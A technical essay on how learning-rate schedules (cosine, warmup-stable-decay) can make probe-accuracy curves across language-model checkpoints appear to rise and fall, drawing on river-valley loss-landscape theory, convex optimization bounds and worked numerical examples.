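# Learning-rate decay and annealing as a source of apparent non-monotonic decodability

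## What do probe curves and learning-rate schedules show?

Learning-rate decay, or annealing, means shrinking the steps by which an optimizer adjusts a neural network as training goes on. Most large language models are trained this way, which complicates research on what a network represents at different points in its training. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of saved copies of the network, then plot how well the probes recover some property, such as whether a sentence is true. Some of the resulting curves rise and then fall, which suggests that the network learned the property and later lost it. Part of the rise or fall could also come from the learning-rate schedule, because in most runs the learning rate was changing over the same period, and that alters the network too.

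### How researchers make a probe curve

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers periodically save the weights during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. To make a probe curve, a researcher loads a checkpoint, keeps its weights frozen and feeds in labelled examples. For each example, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The researcher then trains a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to predict the label from one layer's activations alone, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from the probe's training. Repeating this at every checkpoint gives a curve of accuracy against the amount of training, measured in optimizer steps or in tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The vertical axis shows decodability, which is how well a given kind of probe recovers a property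 from the activations at one layer and one checkpoint.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) follows this procedure closely. It takes the activations at the last token of each sentence, splits them four to one into training and test sets, and fits a separate classifier for every layer of every checkpoint. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) instead averaged activations over the whole sentence and trained probes to separate pairs like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The study used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, saved 1,000 steps apart. Mean accuracy across layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed through step 36,000.

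A score like that should be compared with the score on an untrained network. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed a code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, for Python constructs, such as whether "for" was a real loop or just a word in a comment or string. With shuffled labels the probes scored 0.50, which is chance, but on a network with random weights their median accuracy was 0.653. Some of what a probe picks up therefore comes from the input and the architecture, and only accuracy above the untrained level is evidence of training.

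Probe curves vary in shape. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a probe for truth falls during pretraining of the OLMo-3 models and falls again after the later training stages. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that in EffVit, a vision transformer that classifies images, accuracy at later layers kept improving over training, but accuracy at early layers rose and then declined. The early-layer result is a rise-and-fall curve, meaning that decodability increases over checkpoints and later declines by more than measurement noise.

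What a decline in probe accuracy means depends first on whether the probe was frozen or refitted. Researchers train a refitted probe anew at every checkpoint, but they train a frozen probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others. Further training can move a property to different directions in activation space. A frozen probe still uses the old directions, while a refitted probe can learn the new ones. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used both kinds to decode which item in the prompt went with which name in a model undergoing reinforcement learning on code. Frozen-probe accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and refitted-probe accuracy from 0.864 to 0.792, so about half of the frozen probe's drop remained after refitting. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison does not support treating that half as lost information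 and the rest as movement.

Some frozen probes still work on later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will get a task right, and measured their AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). One design, trained at step 200,000, still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another design's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The shape of a frozen probe's curve can therefore depend as much on the probe as on the network.

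The other choice is between accuracy and margin. Accuracy counts how many examples land on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary. Margin measures how far from the boundary they land, so it can keep moving after accuracy has hit its ceiling. Wilam found exactly this in the trained code model:

| Tokens seen | Median probe accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 |
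| 83.9 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.999 | 14.8 |

The margin rises and then falls while the accuracy stays flat. Three checkpoints are limited evidence for the shape of the curve, but learning-rate decay did not cause the drop in margin between the second and the third. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), Wilam's companion paper, reports that the learning rate was constant across these checkpoints.

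Margins can also mislead, because they depend on the scale of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson measured a close relative of margin, the amount of random noise that brings a probe's accuracy below 0.6. This noise tolerance kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off, and it was much larger in late layers than in early ones. But activations in the late layers were also about eight times as large. Rescaling the noise to match removed most of the difference between layers and flattened the trend that had continued after accuracy levelled off.

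### What a schedule does to the learning rate

Training consists of a very large number of small corrections. At each step the optimizer takes a batch of data and computes the loss, a number for how badly the network predicts that batch. It also computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would grow if that weight increased. Then it moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

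Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, from each weight. If the gradient for some weight is 2, the weight falls by 0.002 when η is 0.001 and by 0.0002 when η is 0.0001. Optimizers such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models, smooth and rescale the gradient first, but they still multiply the result by η. A high learning rate moves the weights further but also makes them fluctuate from batch to batch. Lowering the rate reduces these fluctuations, which can make previously hidden progress visible in the loss.

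A schedule sets η at each step. Write n for the current step, N for the last step, W for the number of warmup steps and P for the peak rate. Nearly every schedule opens with a linear warmup:

η(n) = P × n / W, for n up to W

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, explain that this opening phase steadies early training and lets the model tolerate a higher peak. Under a cosine schedule the rate starts to fall as soon as warmup ends, and follows half a cosine wave down to a minimum m:

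η(n) = m + ½ (P − m) × (1 + cos(π (n − W) / (N − W))), for n from W to N

For language models, m is typically 10% of the peak learning rate, according to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024).

The main alternative is warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. After warmup the rate stays at P through a long stable phase, and it comes down only in the last D steps, the decay or cooldown. Let x be the fraction of the decay already completed, so that x = (n − (N − D)) / D. Two common forms are:

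- linear decay: η = P × (1 − x)
- one-minus-square-root decay: η = P × (1 − √x)

The square-root form lowers the learning rate faster at the start. A quarter of the way into the decay, it has halved the rate, while the linear form has cut it by only a quarter. Hägele and colleagues found that the square-root form consistently gave a lower final loss than linear decay, and that making the cooldown longer than about 20% of the run brought little further improvement.

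Take one run with a warmup over the first 2% of steps. The cosine version ends at 10% of the peak. The WSD versions decay to zero over the last 20% of steps. The learning rate, as a percentage of its peak, is then:

| Share of run completed | Cosine | WSD, linear decay | WSD, one-minus-square-root decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 100 | 100 |
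| 90% | 12.3 | 50 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the WSD run, the checkpoints at 10% and 50% have the same learning rate but different amounts of training. In the cosine run, the learning rate also drops by more than two fifths between them, and no statistical analysis of those two checkpoints alone can separate the effect of the lower rate from that of more training. The WSD run has the same problem, concentrated at the end. Between 80% and 100%, the amount of training grows by a quarter while the learning rate falls from its peak to zero, so a bend in the probe curve there is suspect.

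Real schedules are often hybrids. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) lists the schedules used for several well-known models. OLMo 2 32B's learning rate followed a cosine down to a tenth of its peak, then fell linearly to zero. DeepSeek-V3's stayed at its peak for 10 trillion tokens, followed a cosine down to a tenth of that over the next 4.3 trillion, and finished with two short constant phases at low rates. Anyone probing public checkpoints has to look up which phase each one came from.

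Developers have the same difficulty when they compare their own checkpoints. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese-developed models, gives it as a reason for abandoning the cosine schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a cosine run has already had part of its decay. The team instead kept the main run, or trunk, at a constant learning rate. Whenever it needed a finished model, it copied the current checkpoint and decayed only the copy, called a branch, to zero. The first phase of training for the 8-billion-parameter model ran for 3 million steps, and the branch took 100,000. The OpenCoder record also has a branch, which leaves the trunk at 1.57 trillion tokens and ends at 1.67 trillion. Finished models do not all end their schedules at the same rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a one-minus-square-root decay that stops at 10% of the peak, rather than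 at zero as in LLM-jp-4.

### When a rise or fall is a schedule artifact

Learning-rate decay changes a network's weights and therefore its activations, so a probe that scores differently after decay is still measuring the checkpoint correctly, even if the change is called an "artifact". Dremov and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter language model under WSD and saw its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, drop sharply once the cooldown began at 80% of the run. When they tried cooldowns of different shapes, the perplexity curve followed the shape of the learning rate. Hägele and colleagues computed the loss at points along the straight line between the weights from before and after a cooldown. The loss fell smoothly all the way, which is consistent with the network moving to a better spot in the same basin.

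It is a mistake to attribute a drop in decodability entirely to "more training" when the checkpoints were taken at different learning rates. The probe measurements can be correct, and decodability can really be lower at the later checkpoint, but part of the drop may come from the change in learning rate.

A schedule artifact is a rise or fall in a probe's score that is attributed to the amount of training but disappears when checkpoints are compared at the same stage of their learning-rate schedules. Suppose a refitted probe scores 0.80 at step 500,000, on the trunk, and 0.74 at step 1,000,000, after a decay. To test whether the later training caused the fall, we can copy the network at step 500,000, put the copy through the same decay and probe it. If the copy also scores 0.74, the later training did not cause the fall, so the fall is a schedule artifact. If it scores 0.80, the fall remains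 when both checkpoints have been decayed, so it is not an artifact. A score of 0.77 would mean the schedule caused roughly half of the fall, and I expect mixed cases like this to be common.

Comparing checkpoints at "the same stage" can mean comparing two on the trunk or two at the end of a completed decay. These comparisons can give different results. For example, a property might be equally decodable all along the trunk but more decodable after an early decay than after a late one. A claim about forgetting should therefore include the stage at which it holds.

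The statement that a probe curve fell can mean three different things. One is that the network lost the property, as probably happened in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026). An added training objective pulled a model's activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves, and probes could no longer read content they had read before. Freshly trained probes also failed, so Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. But the failure of a fresh linear probe shows only that the property is no longer linearly readable at that layer. It could persist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at another layer.

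Another claim is that the property became harder for this particular probe to read. In the same paper, Dingeto kept training models and reapplied old probes, whose performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The content was still intact, since a linear map with an offset, fitted without labels to align the new activations with the old, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the representation had also stretched or skewed.

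The remaining claim is that the checkpoints were at different points in their learning-rate schedules. This claim is about the cause of the fall, while the other two, that the property was lost or became unreadable, describe the network afterwards, so it can be true alongside either. For example, learning-rate decay might erase a property so that no refitted probe could decode it. It would still be wrong to say that more training removed the property if the same decay, applied earlier in the run, would have erased it just as thoroughly. Refitting corrects for stale probes but not for unequal learning rates.

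## How can training progress stay hidden until the learning rate falls?

During the stable phase of a WSD run, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a comparable cosine run. The loss then drops sharply during the decay and often ends below that of the cosine run. The decay is short, so the network sees little new data in that time. One explanation is that the network had made most of this progress before the decay, but the high learning rate kept it from showing in the loss. If so, the loss at a checkpoint depends on both how far training has progressed and how much the current learning rate makes the weights fluctuate.

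### A river at the bottom of a valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) gave this explanation its best-known form in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight. They conjecture that for language models this landscape resembles a deep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. Gradient noise from batch to batch repeatedly pushes the weights up the valley's sides. A high learning rate makes these pushes larger but also moves the weights downstream faster.

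The loss then has two parts. The river component is the loss on the river, and it falls as training moves downstream. The hill component is the extra loss from being partway up the hillside, and it shrinks when the learning rate drops.

The formal version relies on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve along which the gradient points exactly in the flattest direction, so nothing pulls the weights sideways. Around this curve they assume that:

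- in every direction but one, the curvature is above γ + 4γ_flat, while in the remaining direction its size is below γ_flat, which keeps the steep sides distinct from the flat floor;
- the flattest direction turns only slowly as the weights move, at a rate limited by a small constant κ;
- the loss is smooth, its curvature never exceeds γ_max, there is only one river in the neighbourhood, and training stays in that neighbourhood.

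Wen and colleagues prove that, without noise, very small steps bring the weights close to the river and then keep them there. With a finite learning rate η and still no noise, k steps carry the weights about as far downstream as continuous descent would in time ηk. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001 therefore cover about the same stretch of river as ten thousand steps at 0.0001.

Their proof requires a learning rate η below γ/(2γ_max²). In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to about 2/γ_max, the familiar limit for a quadratic bowl. Under their assumptions, the new limit is at least 800 times higher. They also added momentum, which most real optimizers use and which makes each update a running average of recent gradients. Momentum of strength β multiplies the highest usable learning rate by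 about (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 19 for the common setting of 0.9. At a given learning rate, momentum barely changes the speed along the river, so the sum of learning rates remains the right measure of distance.

For noisy training, Wen and colleagues simplify further by making the river a straight line and having the noise act only across it. In the stable phase, the expected loss is then the loss at the river point reached after time ηk, plus some small errors and a hill term proportional to η. In the decay phase, the distance downstream follows the sum of all the learning rates so far, while a bound proportional to the current rate limits the hill term. Lowering the rate therefore reduces the hill component without reversing progress along the river.

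### A valley with two weights

The smallest example has one weight x across the valley and one weight y along it:

L(x, y) = γx²/2 − gy

Here γ is the curvature of the sides and g is the slope of the river. Let the gradient noise in x have standard deviation σ. One step of training does this:

- x becomes (1 − ηγ)x plus noise of size ησ
- y becomes y + ηg

The second line has no randomness in it. Every step lowers the river component by ηg². In the first line, the valley side pulls x towards zero and the noise pushes it away again. The two balance when the variance V of x satisfies V = (1 − ηγ)²V + η²σ², which gives:

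V = ησ² / (γ(2 − ηγ))

The average hill component is γV/2, or about ησ²/4 when ηγ is small. The curvature γ almost cancels out because steeper sides keep x closer to the river but raise the loss more for a given displacement.

With γ and σ equal to 1 and g equal to 0.01, the hill component is about 0.026 at η = 0.1 and about 0.0025 at η = 0.01. Cutting the rate tenfold therefore removes 0.024 from the loss. At the higher rate, training lowers the river component by only 0.00001 per step, so it would take about 2,400 steps downstream to achieve the same reduction.

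The reduction also comes quickly. If the rate drops abruptly from 0.1 to 0.01, about 230 steps remove 99% of the excess hill loss. Compare three runs of 2,230 steps that all start at y = 0:

| Learning rate | Sum of learning rates | River component | Hill component | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 22.3 | −0.0022 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 throughout | 223 | −0.0223 | 0.0263 | 0.0040 |
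| 0.1 for 2,000 steps, then 0.01 | 202.3 | −0.0202 | 0.0027 | −0.0175 |

The run at 0.01 has a lower total loss than the run at 0.1, although it has covered a tenth of the distance. The run with a late drop has a much lower loss than either, but it is slightly behind the constant high-rate run along the river because its last 230 steps were short. Some progress continues during the decay, and Wen and colleagues use this in WSD-S, a variant of the schedule that resumes from the decayed checkpoint. If the rate goes back to 0.1, the hill component returns almost completely within about 22 steps.

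Wen and colleagues derived the shape of their decay from the same quadratic. At each step they pick the learning rate that minimizes the next variance, which makes 1/η grow linearly. With the numbers above, this schedule reduces the hill component to 0.0025 in 180 steps.

For the stable phase of a network with d weights, their theorem gives a hill term of (d − 1)ησ²/2, or ησ²/2 for each steep direction, which is twice the value from the quadratic here. The proof approximates the loss near the river and omits the factor of ½ that belongs in front of the curvature term. Restoring that factor gives ησ²/4 per steep direction, which agrees with the exact calculation. At η = 0.1, the printed term gives 0.05 and the true value is 0.026.

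The decay theorem also correctly includes a factor of ½. Its schedule begins by halving the learning rate, before the weights have had time to settle, so half the new rate is a quarter of the old one. These factors don't affect the argument, which requires only that the hill component rise and fall with the learning rate and that the river component follow the sum of the learning rates.

### Looking for the valley in real networks

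Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on web text at a constant learning rate and saved it at 20 and 25 billion tokens. They then measured the loss along the line between the two checkpoints by mixing their weights in varying proportions. The loss dipped in between, like a cross-section of a valley. For comparison, they branched off at 20 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion. Along the line between the start and end of that branch, the loss fell smoothly with no dip, much as Hägele and colleagues had found for their own cooldowns.

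The quadratic explains both shapes. Two checkpoints far apart on the trunk have unrelated sideways displacements, so averaging their weights cancels part of the noise and halves the hill component at the midpoint. The river component falls steadily from one checkpoint to the other. A dip can appear only if the hill component is more than half the river progress between the two checkpoints. In the model's terms, noise was therefore raising this GPT-2's loss by more than half the amount that 5 billion tokens of training lowered it. On the decay branch, one end is high up the side and the other is near the floor, so the loss falls all the way along the line between them.

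This is good evidence for the hill component but weaker evidence for a river, because noisy training in a plain round bowl would produce the same two curves.

Dremov and colleagues looked for the river more directly by plotting the perplexity of their 210-million-parameter model over a plane. One axis ran from the weights before the cooldown to the weights after it, and the other followed ten optimizer steps from the current point. At the start of the cooldown, the plot showed a valley running along the first axis. The valley was fainter midway through, and by the end only a basin was left. The local steps were almost at right angles to the overall direction of improvement, as the theory predicts. But this choice of plane favours the theory, because the first axis joins the start of the cooldown to its result, so the loss was bound to be lower at the far end.

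A more convincing result, to my reading of the theory's needs, comes from their experiment with data order.

 

For each cooldown, Dremov and colleagues trained nine copies of one checkpoint on the same data in different orders, then averaged the nine sets of weights. Averaging cancels random displacements, so the gap between a typical copy and the average measures how much noise worsens the model. A second gap, between the average and a better model from much longer training, measures missing progress. They then tried cooldowns that cut the learning rate immediately before lowering it linearly. Deeper cuts narrowed the first gap and widened the second. A river-valley loss landscape would explain this tradeoff, because smaller steps there both settle the weights and slow their progress along the river. A round bowl gives no particular reason to expect it.

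*AMUSE* (2026) summarises other experiments in which updates confined to the few steepest directions failed to reduce the training loss, while updates confined to the many flatter directions still reduced it. *Through the River* (2025) likewise cites work in which removing the steep part of each update did not harm progress. The same paper treats "river valley" as one of several names, including "ravine" and "ill-conditioned valley", for a picture that several groups reached separately.

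This pattern also appears outside language models. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) compared a 160-million-parameter language model with a 334,000-parameter convolutional network that classifies small photographs. In both, the loss formed a valley along the line between two late stable-phase checkpoints and fell steadily along the line across the cooldown. The direction of travel early in the decay also had higher curvature than the direction just before it, which is consistent with a move down the valley side. To get this match, they stopped the image network before it could fit its data perfectly. The image network also needed a cooldown of 35% of the run to do as well as a cosine schedule, compared with 20% for the language model.

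### An explanation without a valley

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, give a much simpler explanation of the same loss curve. They use a bound from the theory of convex functions, which have a single bowl but may have kinks. For example, |x| has a kink at its minimum, and its slope is 1 in size however close x is to that point. At a fixed learning rate η, every step therefore has length η, and x keeps jumping back and forth over the minimum, getting closer only when the learning rate falls.

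Their bound limits how far the final loss can be above the best achievable loss. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the solution, G a limit on the size of the gradients and T the number of steps. With a constant learning rate, tuned to its best value, the bound is:

(DG/√T) × √(1 + H), where H = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1)

H grows like the logarithm of T. A linear cooldown over a fixed share of the run removes this logarithmic term. For 50,000 steps with a 20% cooldown, the factor multiplying DG/√T falls from about 3.5 to about 2.7, and the improvement occurs during the cooldown. The bound drops sharply late in the run, as does the measured loss of a 210-million-parameter model. Schaipp and colleagues also found this drop in worst-case lower bounds and in a convex toy problem with two weights. The drop largely disappears if the gradients shrink to zero during training.

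The bound also predicts that the best learning rate for a schedule with linear decay from start to finish should be about twice the best rate for a schedule with a 20% cooldown. The best rates in a 124-million-parameter model matched this relationship almost exactly, a more precise test than any of the landscape plots provides.

Schaipp and colleagues raise two objections to their own work. The theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments mostly used AdamW, and neural networks are not convex, as the theory assumes. To see how much this matters, Belloni and colleagues checked at points throughout training whether the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the final weights. It nearly always did in both of their networks, and AdamW's updates pointed at least partly downhill. This property is much weaker than convexity, but it makes the agreement between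 theory and experiments less surprising.

The two accounts overlap more than their presentation suggests. The two-weight valley above is a convex function, and in both accounts the problem is a step that stays too large near the bottom. Both imply that a loss measured at a high learning rate understates how good the network could become after a short decay. They differ on what the decay changes inside the network. In a river valley, progress and noise lie in different directions, so a decay should affect some of what the network has learned more than the rest. The convex bound contains only overall quantities, such as the distance to the solution, so it gives no reason to expect one kind of knowledge to change more than another.

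### Predictable and unpredictable names

Wen and colleagues tested for such a difference with an invented language of cities and names, in which the model has to learn each city's distribution of names. In one city nearly everyone is called Ken, while in another the names are mixed.

They prove that, at the best solution, the total curvature of a city's part of the loss equals 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. This is about 0.02 for two names split 99 to 1 and 0.5 for an even split, so the curvature is about 25 times as large for the unpredictable city. Predictable cities therefore lie along the river, and unpredictable ones make up the valley sides. The same intuition applies to ordinary text. When only one next word is right, a large step towards more confidence does little damage, but when several are plausible, the model has to balance their probabilities, and large steps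 keep overshooting the right balance.

Wen and colleagues created 1,800 cities of each kind, with ten possible names. A toy model trained on these data under WSD reproduced the slow stable phase and the sharp late drop in loss. They then wrote the data out as sentences and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on them twice, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. For each city, they compared the two models' losses on the first token of the name. The decayed model's advantage was larger for cities with less predictable names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. On the predictable cities, its average loss was slightly higher than the constant-rate model's, even though its overall loss was lower.

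A correlation of 0.388 leaves much of the variation between cities unexplained, and this is one fine-tuning experiment on artificial data. Still, the correlation is in the direction the theory requires, and the convex bound makes no prediction about it. The decayed model did slightly worse on predictable cities, but this doesn't show that it forgot them, because Wen and colleagues compared it with a model that had continued at the high rate, not with its own state before the decay. It may have kept everything it knew about those cities and learned less in its final steps, like the run with a late drop in the table above, which ended slightly behind on the river.

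### Where the simple valley breaks down

The theorems assume a one-dimensional river, but the river in Wen and colleagues' own example has many dimensions, because each predictable city in the invented language adds its own flat directions. They define such a river and expect their results to extend to it, and to noisy training on a river that bends, but they leave both proofs to future work. Lu and colleagues' proofs allow a bend, but only without noise. Their experiments included noise, in a 20-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. Higher momentum allowed higher learning rates in that model, but made little difference to the final loss at a fixed rate.

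Another assumption is that the valley keeps nearly the same width all the way down. Belloni and colleagues found that the largest curvature rose during the decay in both of their networks. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) studies a valley whose curvature a(y) varies along the river, where the two components no longer separate cleanly. The slope along the river gains an extra term, a′(y)x²/2, where a′(y) is the rate at which the valley narrows. If the valley narrows downstream, the sideways oscillation pushes the weights back upstream, and a higher learning rate strengthens this push. Lowering the learning rate removes the push and lets the weights enter parts of the valley they could not reach before.

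In that case the decay also allows learning that could not have happened at the high rate, however long the stable phase lasted. Belloni and colleagues similarly interpret their measurements as showing that smaller steps give access to sharper regions. The available experiments do not settle how much of the sharp drop in loss comes from revealing earlier progress and how much comes from new learning. This matters when comparing checkpoints, because a property that appears during the decay might already have been present, or the decay might have produced it.

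The quadratic model makes hill loss proportional to the learning rate because it assumes the noise stays the same size near the bottom of the valley. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, analyzed the case where the noise shrinks with the gradient instead. Plain gradient descent then needs no decay, since its steps shrink on their own. Methods that fix the size of each step, which theorists use as stand-ins for optimizers like Adam, still level off at a loss proportional to η². In simulations with this kind of noise, a cooldown made the final loss worse for plain gradient descent and improved it about a millionfold for the fixed-step methods. If any constant noise remains, every method benefits from a decay. So a tenfold cut in the learning rate might reduce the hill component tenfold or a hundredfold, depending on the noise and the optimizer.

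Finally, a real network has steep directions of many different curvatures, and they settle at different speeds. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) introduced a formula that allows for this, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, used it to work out the best schedules. Write t for the sum of the learning rates up to a given step. The loss above the best achievable level after k steps is then roughly:

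S(t_k) + the sum over earlier steps j of K(t_k − t_j) × η_j²

S is the part that falls as the network learns, and like the river component, it depends only on the summed rates. The rest is noise, with step j adding an amount proportional to η_j² and K giving the share that remains after further training. In the two-weight valley, K shrinks exponentially, so old noise soon vanishes and the noise level depends only on the current rate. With a wide range of curvatures, K shrinks much more slowly, as a power of t. For a mid-range setting of the model, doubling t reduces the remaining old noise by a factor of only about 2.8.

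A low learning rate adds less new noise, but t also grows more slowly, so the old noise takes more steps to fade. Li and colleagues find that this trade-off favours a long stable phase only when the task is hard enough. On easier tasks, the best schedule lowers the learning rate from the start. The slow fading also complicates comparing checkpoints at equal learning rates, because a checkpoint that has only recently come down from a higher rate will still carry more noise than one that has been at the low rate for a long time.

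## When could a schedule make probe accuracy rise and fall?

A high learning rate raises the loss by holding the weights partway up the valley's sides, but it may not lower probe accuracy. The loss depends on how well the network's own output layer uses the activations, while a refitted probe learns its own mapping from them. Many changes that harm the network's predictions therefore don't affect the probe's accuracy.

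### From displaced weights to probe scores

The weights' displacement from the river varies randomly between checkpoints, but at any one checkpoint it is the same for every input. It therefore differs from independent noise on each activation, which would scatter the examples of both classes and make them overlap.

Take a linear layer that turns its input z into h = Wz, where the weight matrix W has an inverse. If oscillation displaces the weights by D, the layer's output becomes:

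h′ = (W + D)z = (I + DW⁻¹)h

Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix multiplying the activations is the same for every example. Unless D happens to make W + D singular, that matrix has an inverse, so it can stretch or rotate the activations but can't merge distinct points.

A linear probe can undo any change of this kind. It gives an activation vector h the score w·h + b and predicts one class if the score is positive. Suppose the activations change to h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant shift. Choose a new probe with weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′·c. Then for every example:

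w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + b

The new probe makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. The argument also works in reverse, using A⁻¹, so the change doesn't affect the best achievable accuracy. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) observes that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is also unchanged. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) proves that the best softmax classifier, the usual kind of linear probe, remains the best once it includes the inverse map.

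A frozen probe keeps its old w and b, so it has no such protection. Suppose that along the probe's direction two equally common classes centre on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at 0 classifies 84.1% of examples correctly. If displaced weights shift both classes up by 1, the old threshold correctly classifies 97.7% of one class but only half of the other, an average of 73.9%. A refitted probe moves the threshold to 1 and restores 84.1% accuracy. Rotation can lower a frozen probe's accuracy further, to chance if the difference between the classes becomes perpendicular to the probe's direction.

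The network's output layer, or readout, falls between the two kinds of probe because it keeps training but can lag behind the activations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, measured this lag in Pythia, a family of open language models. By step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's training, a refitted probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, but the model's readout was still choosing between the two verbs at chance. In the 1-billion-parameter model, passing activations from step 256 through the readout from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats (natural-log units). These experiments concern early learning, not oscillation, but they show that the loss can be poor even when a probe reads the activations well.

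Real networks also have nonlinear layers, where one displacement of the weights can shift the representations of different inputs by different amounts. A ReLU, a common unit, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If displaced weights make that input negative for many examples, the unit outputs zero for all of them, and no probe can recover their differences from that unit. Displacements in earlier layers can also scatter examples of one class that used to lie close together. Changes like these can lower a refitted probe's accuracy, but the river-valley theory gives no estimate of how large they are.

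### Limits of refitting

The invariance holds for the best possible probe, but researchers fit their probes to limited data and usually penalize large weights. If a displacement shrinks a useful direction tenfold, an equivalent probe needs a weight ten times as large in that direction, and a penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times as large for that weight. Rescaling each activation to unit variance before fitting helps only when the shrunken direction lines up with individual activations.

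Some researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce activations to their highest-variance directions before fitting a probe. PCA gives different results after a linear transformation of its inputs (*Discriminative Features via Generalized Eigenvectors*, 2013). In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B's representations, and the model's accuracy on science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.849. If a change in learning rate moves a property from a high-variance direction to a low-variance one, a probe fitted after PCA could lose it even though a probe fitted to the full activations would not.

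When a layer has more neurons than the dataset has examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of its training examples, so its accuracy on new ones depends largely on the regularization penalty and the scale of the activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes a related problem in this setting, where every similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations gives the same result for any representation. *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) warns that probes trained on finite samples may generalize badly even when a perfect linear probe exists. If a drop in accuracy shrinks when the probe gets more training examples or a weaker penalty, the property is probably still linearly available but has become harder to fit.

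### A model with two classes

Now suppose that oscillation does add spread that refitting can't remove. Along the probe's direction, let the activations of two equally common classes follow normal distributions centred on −m and +m, with standard deviation s. The best threshold is zero, and its accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ(m/s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Training increases the class separation m, and the learning rate η changes the spread s. As an illustration, assume:

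s² = 1 + 3η/η_max

The 1 represents ordinary variation within each class, and η_max is the peak learning rate. The second term is proportional to η because the variance of the weights is approximately proportional to η in the two-weight valley. The factor of 3 is arbitrary.

| Stage | Rate, % of peak | m | s | Measured accuracy | Accuracy at the same m with η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warmup | 20 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
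| End of warmup | 100 | 1.3 | 2.00 | 0.742 | 0.903 |
| Late stable phase | 100 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 0.816 | 0.964 |
| After full decay | 0 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The separation grows throughout, and so does the accuracy in the last column, which shows what the accuracy would be if the learning rate decayed instantly from each stage. The measured accuracy dips as the learning rate reaches its peak and jumps when the rate decays. The fall in spread accounts for 0.148 of the 0.155 gained during the decay, and further learning accounts for only 0.007.

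The early dip needs quite strong oscillation. Between the first two stages, s grows by 58%, so accuracy falls only if m grows by less. With these values of m, the dip disappears if the factor of 3 is reduced below about 1.04, so oscillation at the peak rate must roughly double the variance within each class to produce a dip. With a factor of 0.3, the four accuracies are 0.834, 0.873, 0.943 and 0.971, which would look like steady learning.

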